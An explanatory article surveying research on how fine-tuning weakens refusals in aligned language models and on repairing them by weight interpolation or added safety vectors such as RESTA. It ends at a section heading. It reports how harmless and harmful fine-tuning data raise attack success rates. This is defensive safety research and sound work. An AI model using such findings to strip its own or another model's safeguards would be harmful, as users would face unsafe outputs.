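# Restoring safety after fine-tuning by moving a model's weights back toward its aligned version

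## Aligned models, personal fine-tuning and the loss of refusals

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, usually several billion numbers, determine how likely each next token is. Developers release such models after training them to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Companies and individual users often fine-tune a released model, which means they train it further on their own data so that it does a particular task well or writes the way they do. Fine-tuning tends to weaken the refusals, even when the data contain nothing harmful. One family of remedies repairs the fine-tuned model by arithmetic on its weights, moving them part of the way back toward the released model's.

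Such a repair can involve three versions of the same model. The pretrained model has only learned to predict the next token in a large collection of text, so it will continue a request for bomb-making instructions much as it would continue a recipe. Developers then train it on example answers and on human judgments about which answers are better. The result is the aligned model, θ_A, which is the version they release. The fine-tuned model, θ_F, is the aligned model after further training on a task or on one user's data; in the second case it is also a personalized model. Because all three have the same architecture, anyone who has the weights can subtract one version from another, weight by weight. The fine-tuning shift, Δ = θ_F − θ_A, contains every change that fine-tuning made, both wanted and unwanted.

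The word "base" has two meanings in this literature. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the pretrained model. A policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, uses it for models "before customization by the user", which means the aligned ones. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) uses it both ways. Some repairs subtract the pretrained model's weights from the aligned model's, so a reader who picks the wrong pair of models ends up with a different correction.

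### Small adapters on a shared model

Fine-tuning every weight produces a second full copy of the model, which is expensive to make and worse to store once per user. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the now standard way around this. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to them. Take a weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns. LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with d_out rows and r columns, and A with r rows and d_in columns. Their product has the same shape as W, and the model runs with

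W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

where α is a scaling factor chosen in advance and the rank r is small, often between 8 and 64. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 16, the two thin matrices hold about 131,000 numbers against 16.8 million in W, or less than 1%. The pair is a LoRA adapter, and the term (α/r) · BA is exactly the fine-tuning shift for that matrix. Remove the adapter and the original model is back, unaltered.

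*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a personalization scheme called OPPU, for "One PEFT Per User". Everyone shares one frozen model, and each person owns a small adapter trained on their own history. The motive was partly privacy, since users need not hand that history to a central service. The adapters raised accuracy from 47.8% to 60.0% on tagging movies as a given user would, but only from 65.9% to 68.3% on guessing which paper a given researcher would cite. The shared model was a Llama-2-7B tuned for each task, not an aligned chat model, so OPPU demonstrates the arrangement but provides little evidence about refusals. If a provider puts such adapters on an aligned model, though, the aligned weights θ_A stay unchanged beneath every user's adapter, so a repair that needs them requires no extra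 setup.

### How far harmless data weaken refusals

Researchers usually test a model's safety by giving it a fixed list of harmful requests and having a judge, normally another language model, decide whether each answer is harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that get a harmful answer, so a lower ASR means a safer model. The name comes from research on deliberate attacks, but the measure works equally well when there is no attacker.

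Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Besides experiments with harmful training data, they fine-tuned two aligned models for one pass on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers, so careless settings explain some of the damage.

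Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They also tracked its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets about 25%.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ASR | MMLU |
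|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The headline figure needs careful reading because the model also lost general ability. Its score on a general exam fell 14 points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it did little better than guessing. The LoRA rows are closer to how people personalize models. With LoRA, 100 examples did no harm, but 5,000 raised the attack success rate to 44.8% while general knowledge fell by only three points. Under the same LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's attack success rate rose only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

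How much safety a model loses also depends on the content of the fine-tuning data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) aligned a LLaMA2-7B model themselves and then fine-tuned it with LoRA on three harmless tasks. The attack success rate (ASR) was 66.0% after fine-tuning on school mathematics, 46.4% after Python code and 6.2% after labelling the sentiment of movie reviews.

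Vishnubhotla and colleagues are less sure that the effect is general. They chose their training settings by task accuracy, as a practitioner would, and found that their two 8-billion-parameter models usually finished about as safe as they began. A smaller Qwen model, which was unusually unsafe at the start, mostly became safer. The results also depended on the test. A Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics looked safer than its aligned version on one list of harmful requests and less safe on another. Some models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these non-answers as unsafe. Fine-tuning therefore often reduces refusals, sometimes drastically, but not always, and a single ASR figure is only a rough measure of the change.

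### Why refusals weaken

One explanation, argued by Qi and colleagues, is that alignment training mostly changes the odds of the first few tokens of an answer and the rest follows from those, so fine-tuning can easily undo it. When they put 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no alignment training, to open with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they fine-tuned the aligned chat model, the odds of the first tokens shifted most, and six training steps raised the ASR from 1.5% to 87.9%. That run used harmful examples, so it is an extreme case. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), who had personalized assistants in mind, also found the largest shifts in the opening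 tokens, but there were marked shifts later in the answers too. Leaving the first five tokens of every answer out of the training improved safety but made the model less useful.

Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of safety as forgetting. A network that learns one task and then another tends to lose the first, and here the first task is safety. They support this view with an experiment in which they stored safety examples, together with the aligned model's outputs on them, and mixed these in during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the mathematics data, ASR was 0.5%, compared with 66.0% without the stored examples, and the mathematics score was about three points lower.

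Guo and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning makes a model forget much of its safety training. They measured which tokens were favored at each layer when the model received a harmful request. After fine-tuning, refusal tokens still gained strength through the layers, but compliance tokens gained more. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the ASR back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones. Two of their other arguments are weaker. Copying the last layer's state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal, but only the output step comes after that layer, so this result was almost guaranteed. They also found that forcing a response to begin with "I'm sorry" brings back many refusals, which they take as a sign that safety knowledge survives, but a similar opening works on a pretrained model that has had no safety training. The ten-example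 result still suggests that the capacity to refuse may be present but outweighed, in which case a small correction to the weights might be enough to restore refusals.

Other researchers study the refusal direction, which is the difference between a network's average internal activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Pushing activations along this direction makes the model refuse, and removing it makes the model comply. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, recomputed the direction during fine-tuning and compared it with the original. It drifted in all three models they tried, most sharply in the first pass through the data. Adding a training penalty that held activations steady along the original direction reduced the loss of safety, which is some evidence that the drift is a cause of that loss. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, model refusal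 as a small cone of directions and argue that general forgetting cannot account for the damage, though their main demonstration uses ten harmful examples.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found a similar drift in a model's weights. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and measured how much the accumulated change in its weights pointed toward those of a model trained on harmful data. The weights moved in that direction throughout fine-tuning. The model's safety score fell from about 5 to 4 while the drift was fastest, then to below 1 as the drift slowed. If safety drops sharply once the weights pass a certain point, moving them a short way back may be enough to restore it.

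### Measuring a repair

A low ASR is not enough, since a model that refuses everything scores zero. A related measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. It is not simply the reverse of ASR, because a model can respond to a harmful request without refusing or doing harm, for instance by explaining the danger and pointing to help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that their Alpaca-trained models complied more often than they gave harmful answers.

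Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which a model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Safer models often over-refuse more. When Alssum and colleagues mixed some harmful examples into the mathematics data, their replay method cut ASR from 76.7% to 2.3% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.3% to 14.4%.

Then there is what the user wanted in the first place. The task score s measures that, whether as accuracy on mathematics problems or as a match with a person's own writing. Retention is the share of the gain from fine-tuning that survives the repair:

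retention = (s_repaired − s_aligned) / (s_fine-tuned − s_aligned)

Subtracting the aligned model's score before comparing the repaired and fine-tuned models makes a large difference. In the experiments of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, an aligned Llama model solved 45.9% of a set of mathematics problems and the fine-tuned version solved 68.5%. With Safe LoRA, a repair that edits the adapter, the most accurate version scored 67.8%, a retention of 97%. The safest version scored 49.7%, which is 73% of the fine-tuned score but a retention of only 17%, so most of the gain from fine-tuning was lost. Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked each version from several training runs, so the two are not repairs of the same model. When the gain is small, small changes in score have a large effect on retention. In the citation task of Tan and colleagues, the personal adapter added 2.4 points, so a drop of 1.2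 points would halve retention.

### Repairs to a finished model

A post hoc repair starts from the finished model. It does not need the user's data and usually involves no further training. Replay and training penalties are not post hoc, because they require control of the fine-tuning run. A provider holding thousands of adapters without their training data cannot change how they were trained, but it can edit their weights. *CSULoRA* (2026) is purely post hoc. It applies a fixed calculation that takes a finished adapter and returns a corrected one of the same rank and structure. Someone still has to run harmful test requests to see whether the correction was strong enough.

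The simplest of these repairs, interpolation, moves the whole model back toward the aligned one by setting its weights to θ_A + λΔ, where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the fine-tuning shift that is kept. Another, used by RESTA, adds a safety vector, the weight difference between an aligned model and a less safe counterpart, scaled by a strength γ. Selective repairs, such as Safe LoRA and the layer-merging method SafeMERGE, correct only the layers or weights that seem responsible for safety. Sceptics question the premise behind all these methods, that changing the weights can restore safety without disturbing what the user taught the model. Du and colleagues say that simple merging often leaves models unstable. When Alssum and colleagues tried a merging method after fine-tuning on code, ASR fell from 46.4% to 9.3%, but the coding score also fell, from 20.7% to 14.6%. A model that again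 refuses the requests in a safety test may still be unsafe in ways the test does not cover.

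## The case for blending the whole model back toward the aligned one

People who favor interpolation take a simple view of the damage. Fine-tuning moved the weights away from a model that refused harmful requests, and the further they moved, the more refusals were at risk. The cure is therefore to shrink the whole movement. Interpolation does this by taking a weighted average of the two models:

θ(λ) = θ_A + λΔ = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_F

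Lowering λ shrinks the distance from the aligned model in the same proportion. The formula does not depend on which weights produce refusals, so nobody has to identify them. The repair also needs no safety data and no pretrained model, which developers do not always publish.

### From image models to language models

The method comes from image recognition, where Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced it as WiSE-FT in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They worked mainly with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with captions and does fairly well on photographs, sketches and sculptures. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, made it better at ImageNet but worse at less familiar kinds of image. Blending the weights of the original and fine-tuned models recovered much of the lost accuracy on those images. Accuracy on five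 unfamiliar test sets was 4 to 6 points higher than with earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.6 points. They recommended equal shares of the two models when nothing else guides the choice. As with the loss of refusals, fine-tuning had improved one ability and damaged another that the earlier model already had.

Blending weights also helps language models, at least in mathematics. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on mathematics problems. With more training, a single attempt at a problem was more often right, but repeated attempts became so alike that the chance of at least one success in many attempts fell. Averaging a late checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) equally with one from the end of the first pass through the data restored almost all of that chance and also made single attempts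 more accurate. The early checkpoint had already had some fine-tuning, so this was not quite a blend with the original model, and the experiments did not measure safety. They do suggest that averaging can recover something lost in fine-tuning while keeping what was gained.

### One adapter, every blend

For a LoRA adapter, interpolation is a single multiplication:

W(λ) = W + λ · (α/r) · BA

The provider can produce every blend from one stored adapter by reducing the adapter's strength. It can run the adapter at λ = 0.4 for one purpose and at 0.8 for another, or return to full strength, without saving a new model. The easiest way to do this is to change the adapter's scaling factor. An adapter with α = 16 and r = 8 has a factor of 2, so a half-strength blend uses a factor of 1.

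An easy mistake is to multiply both B and A by λ. This gives (λB)(λA) = λ²BA, so a blend meant to keep half of the fine-tuning shift keeps only a quarter, and an intended λ of 0.7 becomes 0.49. Refusals would then look easier to restore than they are, and personalization more fragile. This can happen when someone runs a general merging tool on adapter files, because such tools average B and A separately. Scaling only one of the two matrices by λ, or each by the square root of λ, avoids the error. If the training run also changed weights outside the adapter, such as the table that turns tokens into vectors, those changes need the same λ.

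With full fine-tuning, by contrast, the provider has to keep the whole of Δ, which is also hard to compress accurately. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning on safety examples changed most layers in many directions, which a pair of thin matrices could only approximate.

### Spherical and sparse variants

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of interpolation as a safety repair in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. Besides the linear formula, they tried two variants from the model-merging literature, SLERP and DARE.

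SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. With φ as the angle between them, the blend is

[sin((1 − λ)φ) / sin φ] · θ_A + [sin(λφ) / sin φ] · θ_F

*SimMerge* (2026) applies SLERP layer by layer, after scaling each layer's weights to unit length to find the angle φ. *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) explains that SLERP avoids a problem with linear blending, in which a straight line between two nearly opposite vectors passes close to zero and would leave a network with tiny weights. This problem doesn't arise between an aligned model and its own fine-tuned version. A LoRA adapter normally changes a matrix only slightly, so φ is close to zero and the two SLERP coefficients approach 1 − λ and λ. Implementations commonly switch to the linear formula when the vectors are nearly parallel.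 For this repair, SLERP should be almost the same as linear blending at a given λ.

Before blending, DARE ("drop and rescale") sets a random share p of the fine-tuning changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average change the same. With p = 0.9, one change in ten is kept, at ten times its size. DARE is meant to stop several fine-tuned models from interfering with one another during merging, so it is less useful for a repair that involves only one fine-tuning shift.

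### Why the average of two networks works at all

Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging every layer of two neural networks typically produces a network no more accurate than an untrained one. Two networks trained separately may do the same job with their internal units in a different order, in which case averaging mixes unrelated units. This is less of a problem for a fine-tuned model because it began as an exact copy of the aligned one, so most of its units still do the same things.

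When two networks share part of their training like this, the straight line between their weights often stays low in loss, the error that training reduces. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. Wortsman and colleagues found such a line between CLIP and its fine-tuned version but left the shape of the surrounding landscape as an open question. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), which blends models that generate motion, states more fully that the models should start from the same weights and learn related tasks. Linear mode connectivity is an observed regularity and isn't guaranteed to hold for any particular user's data.

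If the loss stays low along the line between the two models, blending them does no great harm. Whether blending is a good repair also depends on how the loss curves along that line. Suppose the task loss is lowest at the fine-tuned model and rises with the square of the distance from it, while the safety loss is lowest at the aligned model and rises in the same way. A blend that lies a fraction λ of the way from the aligned model to the fine-tuned one then keeps 1 − (1 − λ)² of the task improvement and only λ² of the safety damage.

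| λ | Task improvement kept | Safety damage left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 9% |

Under these assumptions, the midpoint keeps three quarters of the benefit and removes three quarters of the harm, which is much better than half of each. Real loss curves may not be parabolas, and the trade-off gets worse if the two losses conflict more directly or if fine-tuning has moved the model a long way.

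A blend can even outperform the fine-tuned model on the task. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which blends models trained toward different goals, speculates that averaging also acts as regularization, meaning that it reduces the effect of chance in a single training run. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples has probably learned some quirks of those examples, and a small step back toward the aligned model may remove them.

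### Whether refusals return suddenly or gradually

An influential study suggests that safety returns suddenly as a model's weights move back toward the aligned version. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) pushed the weights of four aligned models in random directions, in small steps, and gave each altered model 80 requests from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed for some distance, then jumped almost all at once. They named the flat region the "safety basin". Scores on general knowledge questions, by contrast, declined gradually from the start.

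They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and saved the weights after each of five passes. Each pass took the model further from its aligned version, until it was outside the basin and its ASR on the full list was 95.4%. When they added 100 safe examples to the training data, the model stayed inside the basin and its ASR was 0.2%. If a model fine-tuned on harmless data behaves the same way, lowering λ will not make it safer until the weights cross the edge of the basin. Refusals will then return nearly all at once, and lowering λ any further would reduce personalization without improving safety.

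This inference is weak because fine-tuning does not move weights in a random direction. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the path of training. Peng and colleagues make this point themselves, so they plotted their fine-tuning runs along the line between the first and last weights. The basin's width in random directions is a poor guide to where a particular fine-tuning shift leaves the basin. They proposed using the basin's average depth to predict how well a model would withstand fine-tuning, but the evidence was weak. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama-2, which had the deeper basin, had an ASR of 85.2%, against 89.2% for Vicuna.

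Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B along actual fine-tuning shifts, scaled to the same length as random noise for comparison. Along the shift to an official later release of the model, safety held up about as well as under random noise. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, the collection of ordinary instructions, gave a narrower and sharper basin. Along a shift produced by harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

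They also proved a bound that seems at first to vindicate the view that distance is what matters. Add random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight and average the model's safety score over many draws of the noise. When fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, that averaged score can change by at most

‖Δ‖ / (σ√(2π))

where ‖Δ‖ is the total distance moved. Interpolation multiplies the distance by λ and so multiplies the bound by λ as well. The trouble is the size of the numbers. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, Chen and colleagues established a tolerance of σ = 0.003, and with that value the bound allows a total loss of safety once ‖Δ‖ reaches about 0.0075. Changing each of 7 billion weights by a single millionth already amounts to a distance of 0.084. Yet random noise at σ = 0.003 moves the weights a distance of roughly 250, and the model still kept an average safety score of at least 90%.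 The theorem has to allow for the worst possible direction, and the gap between 0.0075 and 250 suggests how much direction can matter.

Two other findings suggest that distance is not the whole explanation. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured harmfulness after every pass through the data and found that it generally rose during the first two passes and then fell, while accuracy on the task kept rising. Harm therefore did not increase steadily with longer training, though they did not report how far the weights had moved. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the model stayed safe over much larger movements along a safety vector, which they call the alignment direction, than along shifts that came from harmful fine-tuning. They describe the safe region as a "narrow safety basin". Interpolation shrinks every part of the fine-tuning shift equally, so it may remove harmless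 learning along with the part that does the damage.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence for moving the weights back gradually. The researchers worked largely with small networks trained on an artificial language in which certain combinations of instruction and subject counted as unsafe. They started from a network that could follow instructions but had no safety training, then added a growing share of the weight change that safety training makes. The network's internal responses to safe and unsafe requests moved steadily apart, while its behavior on safe requests stayed essentially the same. Adding more than the full change strengthened the weakest of their safety training methods, including against jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusals). Repairing a fine-tuned model instead means reversing the weight change from a user's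 fine-tuning, so the result applies only to the extent that fine-tuning has undone the change from safety training.

The two pictures can be reconciled. Chen and colleagues found that basins appear when each answer is scored as right or wrong, whereas scores based on word probabilities give smooth curves. The probability a model assigns to refusing can therefore rise gradually as λ falls, while its answer to any one request switches from compliance to refusal at a particular value. Different requests are likely to switch at different values, so the ASR over a long list would fall gradually. It would drop suddenly only if most of the requests switched at about the same value.

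### The test on three model families

Farn and colleagues fine-tuned three aligned models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on harmless data for four tasks: reasoning, answering patients' questions, writing code and calling software tools. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters and averaged the results over three random seeds. Most runs lasted 500 steps of eight examples each, and the tool-calling runs lasted 200 steps. For each blend, they tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that did best on the task's validation data.

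They tested safety on AdvBench and on HEx-PHI, a list of 330 harmful instructions in eleven categories, and used WildGuard, an open classifier, to judge the responses. They made the requests directly, without jailbreaks. Each cell in the table gives results for the aligned model, the fine-tuned model and the linear blend, in that order. Reasoning and code scores are percentages. The medical and tool scores measure similarity to a reference answer, with 1 as a perfect match.

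| Model and task | Task score | AdvBench ASR (%) | HEx-PHI ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, reasoning | 61.3 / 67.8 / 69.2 | 0.0 / 4.3 / 0.6 | 1.2 / 12.4 / 6.4 |
| Llama, medical | 0.524 / 0.571 / 0.574 | 0.0 / 30.1 / 0.3 | 1.2 / 38.9 / 4.1 |
| Llama, code | 71.6 / 74.2 / 75.3 | 0.0 / 2.3 / 0.7 | 1.2 / 11.7 / 4.3 |
| Llama, tools | 0.898 / 0.899 / 0.927 | 0.0 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 1.2 / 3.5 / 2.4 |
| Gemma, reasoning | 29.0 / 39.2 / 40.1 | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.5 / 0.0 |
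| Gemma, medical | 0.515 / 0.525 / 0.524 | 0.6 / 1.4 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 1.9 / 1.2 |
| Gemma, code | 52.0 / 52.6 / 53.0 | 0.6 / 2.8 / 1.7 | 0.0 / 5.8 / 3.0 |
| Gemma, tools | 0.728 / 0.880 / 0.879 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 24.2 / 65.9 / 67.0 | 0.4 / 2.4 / 1.0 | 9.1 / 17.9 / 12.3 |
| Qwen, medical | 0.527 / 0.575 / 0.572 | 0.4 / 0.8 / 0.5 | 9.1 / 12.4 / 11.1 |
| Qwen, code | 85.9 / 88.1 / 89.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.3 | 9.1 / 8.0 / 7.9 |
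| Qwen, tools | 0.936 / 0.937 / 0.949 | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.1 | 9.1 / 8.1 / 9.4 |

The task scores are the strongest part of the case. The blend scored higher than the fine-tuned model in nine of the twelve combinations and kept at least 89% of the gain from fine-tuning in the other three. Safety also improved, most strikingly for Llama after medical training, where harmful answers to the 330 HEx-PHI requests fell from about 128 to about 13. The aligned model gave about four, however, and every Llama blend had an ASR on HEx-PHI between two and five times the aligned model's.

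Most of these models had lost little safety during fine-tuning. On AdvBench, the fine-tuned model's ASR was below 3% in ten of the twelve combinations, so the impressive figures come largely from one model and one task. The models also usually lost much less safety than the Llama model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 examples.

Farn and colleagues chose λ for task performance alone, so the recovered refusals were a by-product of looking for the best task model. The table therefore does not show the safest blend available, and a provider could instead choose λ to meet a safety threshold. When Farn and colleagues plotted the results for every λ, the points formed smooth curves, with safety and task performance changing together. This suggests that refusals return gradually, though averaging over three seeds would also smooth out a sudden jump.

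The results for SLERP and DARE show that choosing λ by task score is risky. On the medical task with Llama, SLERP scored 0.579 and DARE 0.576, slightly above the linear blend's 0.574. Their ASRs on HEx-PHI were 24.3% and 23.4%, against 4.1% for the linear blend. SLERP is nearly identical to linear blending at the same λ, so tuning on the validation data probably led to a different λ for it. If so, a λ that raised the task score by 0.005 also raised ASR by 20 points. On the code task, where the three methods had similar task scores, their ASRs were similar too.

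For comparison, Farn and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls the trained weights toward zero. Both are standard ways of keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely, but neither helped much. On the medical task with Llama, the AdvBench ASR was still 22.3% with dropout and 23.3% with weight decay, and on reasoning both did worse than plain fine-tuning. They should have tested stronger weight decay. Applied to a LoRA adapter, weight decay pulls the model toward its aligned version just as interpolation does. But at the learning rate they used, even their largest setting would directly shrink each matrix by only about 2.5% over 500 steps, while a blend at λ = 0.5 removes half of the update.

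The benefit held across model sizes, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for Qwen and from 2 to 9 billion for Gemma. It was less consistent across types of harm. Medical and reasoning training had made Llama more harmful in all eleven HEx-PHI categories, with some of the largest increases in malware, fraud and political campaigning. Blending reduced harmful answers in most categories, but not all. Farn and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the blended models also refused harmless requests more often.

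They also tested one other ability, following precise instructions such as a required format or length. Fine-tuning had made Llama worse at this, especially the reasoning and medical training. Blending recovered most of the loss, although nobody had chosen λ to improve instruction-following. This is what one would expect if part of the damage comes from how far fine-tuning moved the weights. If the damage were confined to refusals, there would be no reason for the same λ to restore instruction-following too.

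## The case for adding a safety direction to the weights

Interpolation shrinks everything that fine-tuning did, including what the user wanted from it. People who prefer safety vectors consider that wasteful. They think fine-tuning does a specific kind of damage: along with the useful changes, it moves the weights some way in a direction that weakens refusals. Anyone who can find that direction can push the weights back along it and leave the rest alone. The repaired model is then

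θ_F + γv

where v is the safety vector and γ is its strength. Interpolation has the same form, because keeping a share λ of the fine-tuning shift is the same as adding the vector −Δ with strength 1 − λ. The two camps therefore disagree about which way to move the weights. Interpolation moves them straight toward the aligned model, whatever lies on the way.

### Task arithmetic

The method grew out of *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022). They subtracted a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights after fine-tuning and called the difference a task vector. Adding this vector to a model's weights should improve its performance on the task, and subtracting it should reduce that performance. A scaling factor, chosen on held-out data, sets how much of the vector to add or subtract.

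Their experiment with toxic text comes closest to a safety repair. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the effect depended on the vector's direction, not just its size. Training the model directly to make toxic text less likely removed all toxic outputs but ruined the model, pushing perplexity above ten billion.

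Adding task vectors also worked well. With image classifiers, adding the vectors for two tasks to one model preserved 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialized models, and adding all eight preserved 91.2%. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors from different tasks were usually close to perpendicular, though those from related tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, overlapped more. They speculated that being nearly perpendicular kept the vectors from interfering with each other. This explanation is uncertain because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with this many dimensions, and two perpendicular changes to a network's weights can still affect the same behavior.

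The practice has some theoretical support. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that adding task vectors works in a nonlinear transformer, the kind of network behind language models, when the tasks are unrelated or aligned and the vectors are suitably scaled. The tasks in the proof are simple two-way classifications. Personalization that teaches a model to go along with whatever its user asks may conflict with refusing, in which case the proof's conditions would not hold.

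Like interpolation, the arithmetic depends on the models sharing a starting point, as Song and Zheng stress in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). Personalized models built on one aligned model meet this condition, so a provider can compute a safety vector once and add it to every user's model. With LoRA, the vector can be an adapter used alongside the user's own.

### RESTA's derivation

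Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, applied task arithmetic to lost refusals. Their method, RESTA (short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic"), starts by splitting the fine-tuning shift in two:

Δ = Δ_wanted − κv

Here Δ_wanted is the change the user was after, and κ is how far fine-tuning moved the weights against the safety vector. Adding γ times the vector to the fine-tuned model gives

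θ_F + γv = θ_A + Δ_wanted − (κ − γ)v

The remaining error is κ − γ. If γ equals κ, the damage cancels out and all of the wanted change stays intact. If γ is smaller, some of the damage remains. If γ is larger, the model ends up further along the safety vector than the aligned model.

We can split Δ this way for any vector v and any number κ, because Δ_wanted is defined as whatever remains, so the algebra alone proves nothing about real models. RESTA works only if that remainder contains what the user wanted and does no harm itself. The derivation also doesn't give a value for κ, which will differ between fine-tuned models. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout.

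### What makes a safety vector pure

An obvious candidate for v is the aligned model minus the pretrained model. This difference contains everything alignment training taught the model, which includes following instructions and holding a conversation as well as refusing. *Chat Vector* (2023) subtracts the pretrained Llama 2 from the chat version and adds the difference to a Llama 2 model that has had further pretraining in another language. The resulting model answers questions and declines inappropriate requests in that language. This is convenient for someone building a chat model, but adding the difference to a personalized model to restore safety would also push it toward the generic assistant's way of answering, which the user may have trained away.

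Bhardwaj and colleagues get a purer safety vector by deliberately making a copy of the aligned model less safe but about as helpful, then subtracting the copy's weights from the aligned model's. Both models can follow instructions, so most of that ability cancels out. The vector's purity depends on how little else changed in the copy.

### A toy example in two dimensions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that only two directions in a model's weights matter, one for personalization and one for safety, and that the aligned model is at (0, 0). Fine-tuning moves it to (1.0, −0.6), so it gains 1.0 in personalization and loses 0.6 in safety. Suppose also that refusals return once the safety coordinate rises to −0.3.

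Interpolation multiplies both coordinates by λ. Raising safety from −0.6 to −0.3 requires λ = 0.5, which also halves personalization. Adding a pure safety vector, (0, 1), with γ = 0.3 reaches the same level of safety without reducing personalization. An impure vector, (−0.5, 1), removes half a unit of personalization for each unit of safety it adds, so γ = 0.3 leaves personalization at 0.85.

| Repair | Personalization | Safety |
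|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Pure vector, γ = 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Impure vector, γ = 0.3 | 0.85 | −0.3 |
| Pure vector, γ = 1 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Impure vector, γ = 1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |

In the last two rows, γ is too large. With the pure vector, the model exceeds the aligned model's safety by 0.4, which in practice could mean over-refusal. With the impure vector, it exceeds it by the same amount and also loses as much personalization as it would under interpolation. At γ = 2, the impure vector would remove all of the personalization.

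A vector can remove some personalization and still do better than interpolation in this example. Interpolation is equivalent to adding the vector (−1.67, 1) with γ = 0.3, so any vector that removes less than 1.67 units of personalization per unit of safety it adds does better. The example assumes that the two directions are independent and that moving twice as far has twice the effect, but neither assumption can be relied on in a real network.

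### RESTA on Llama 2

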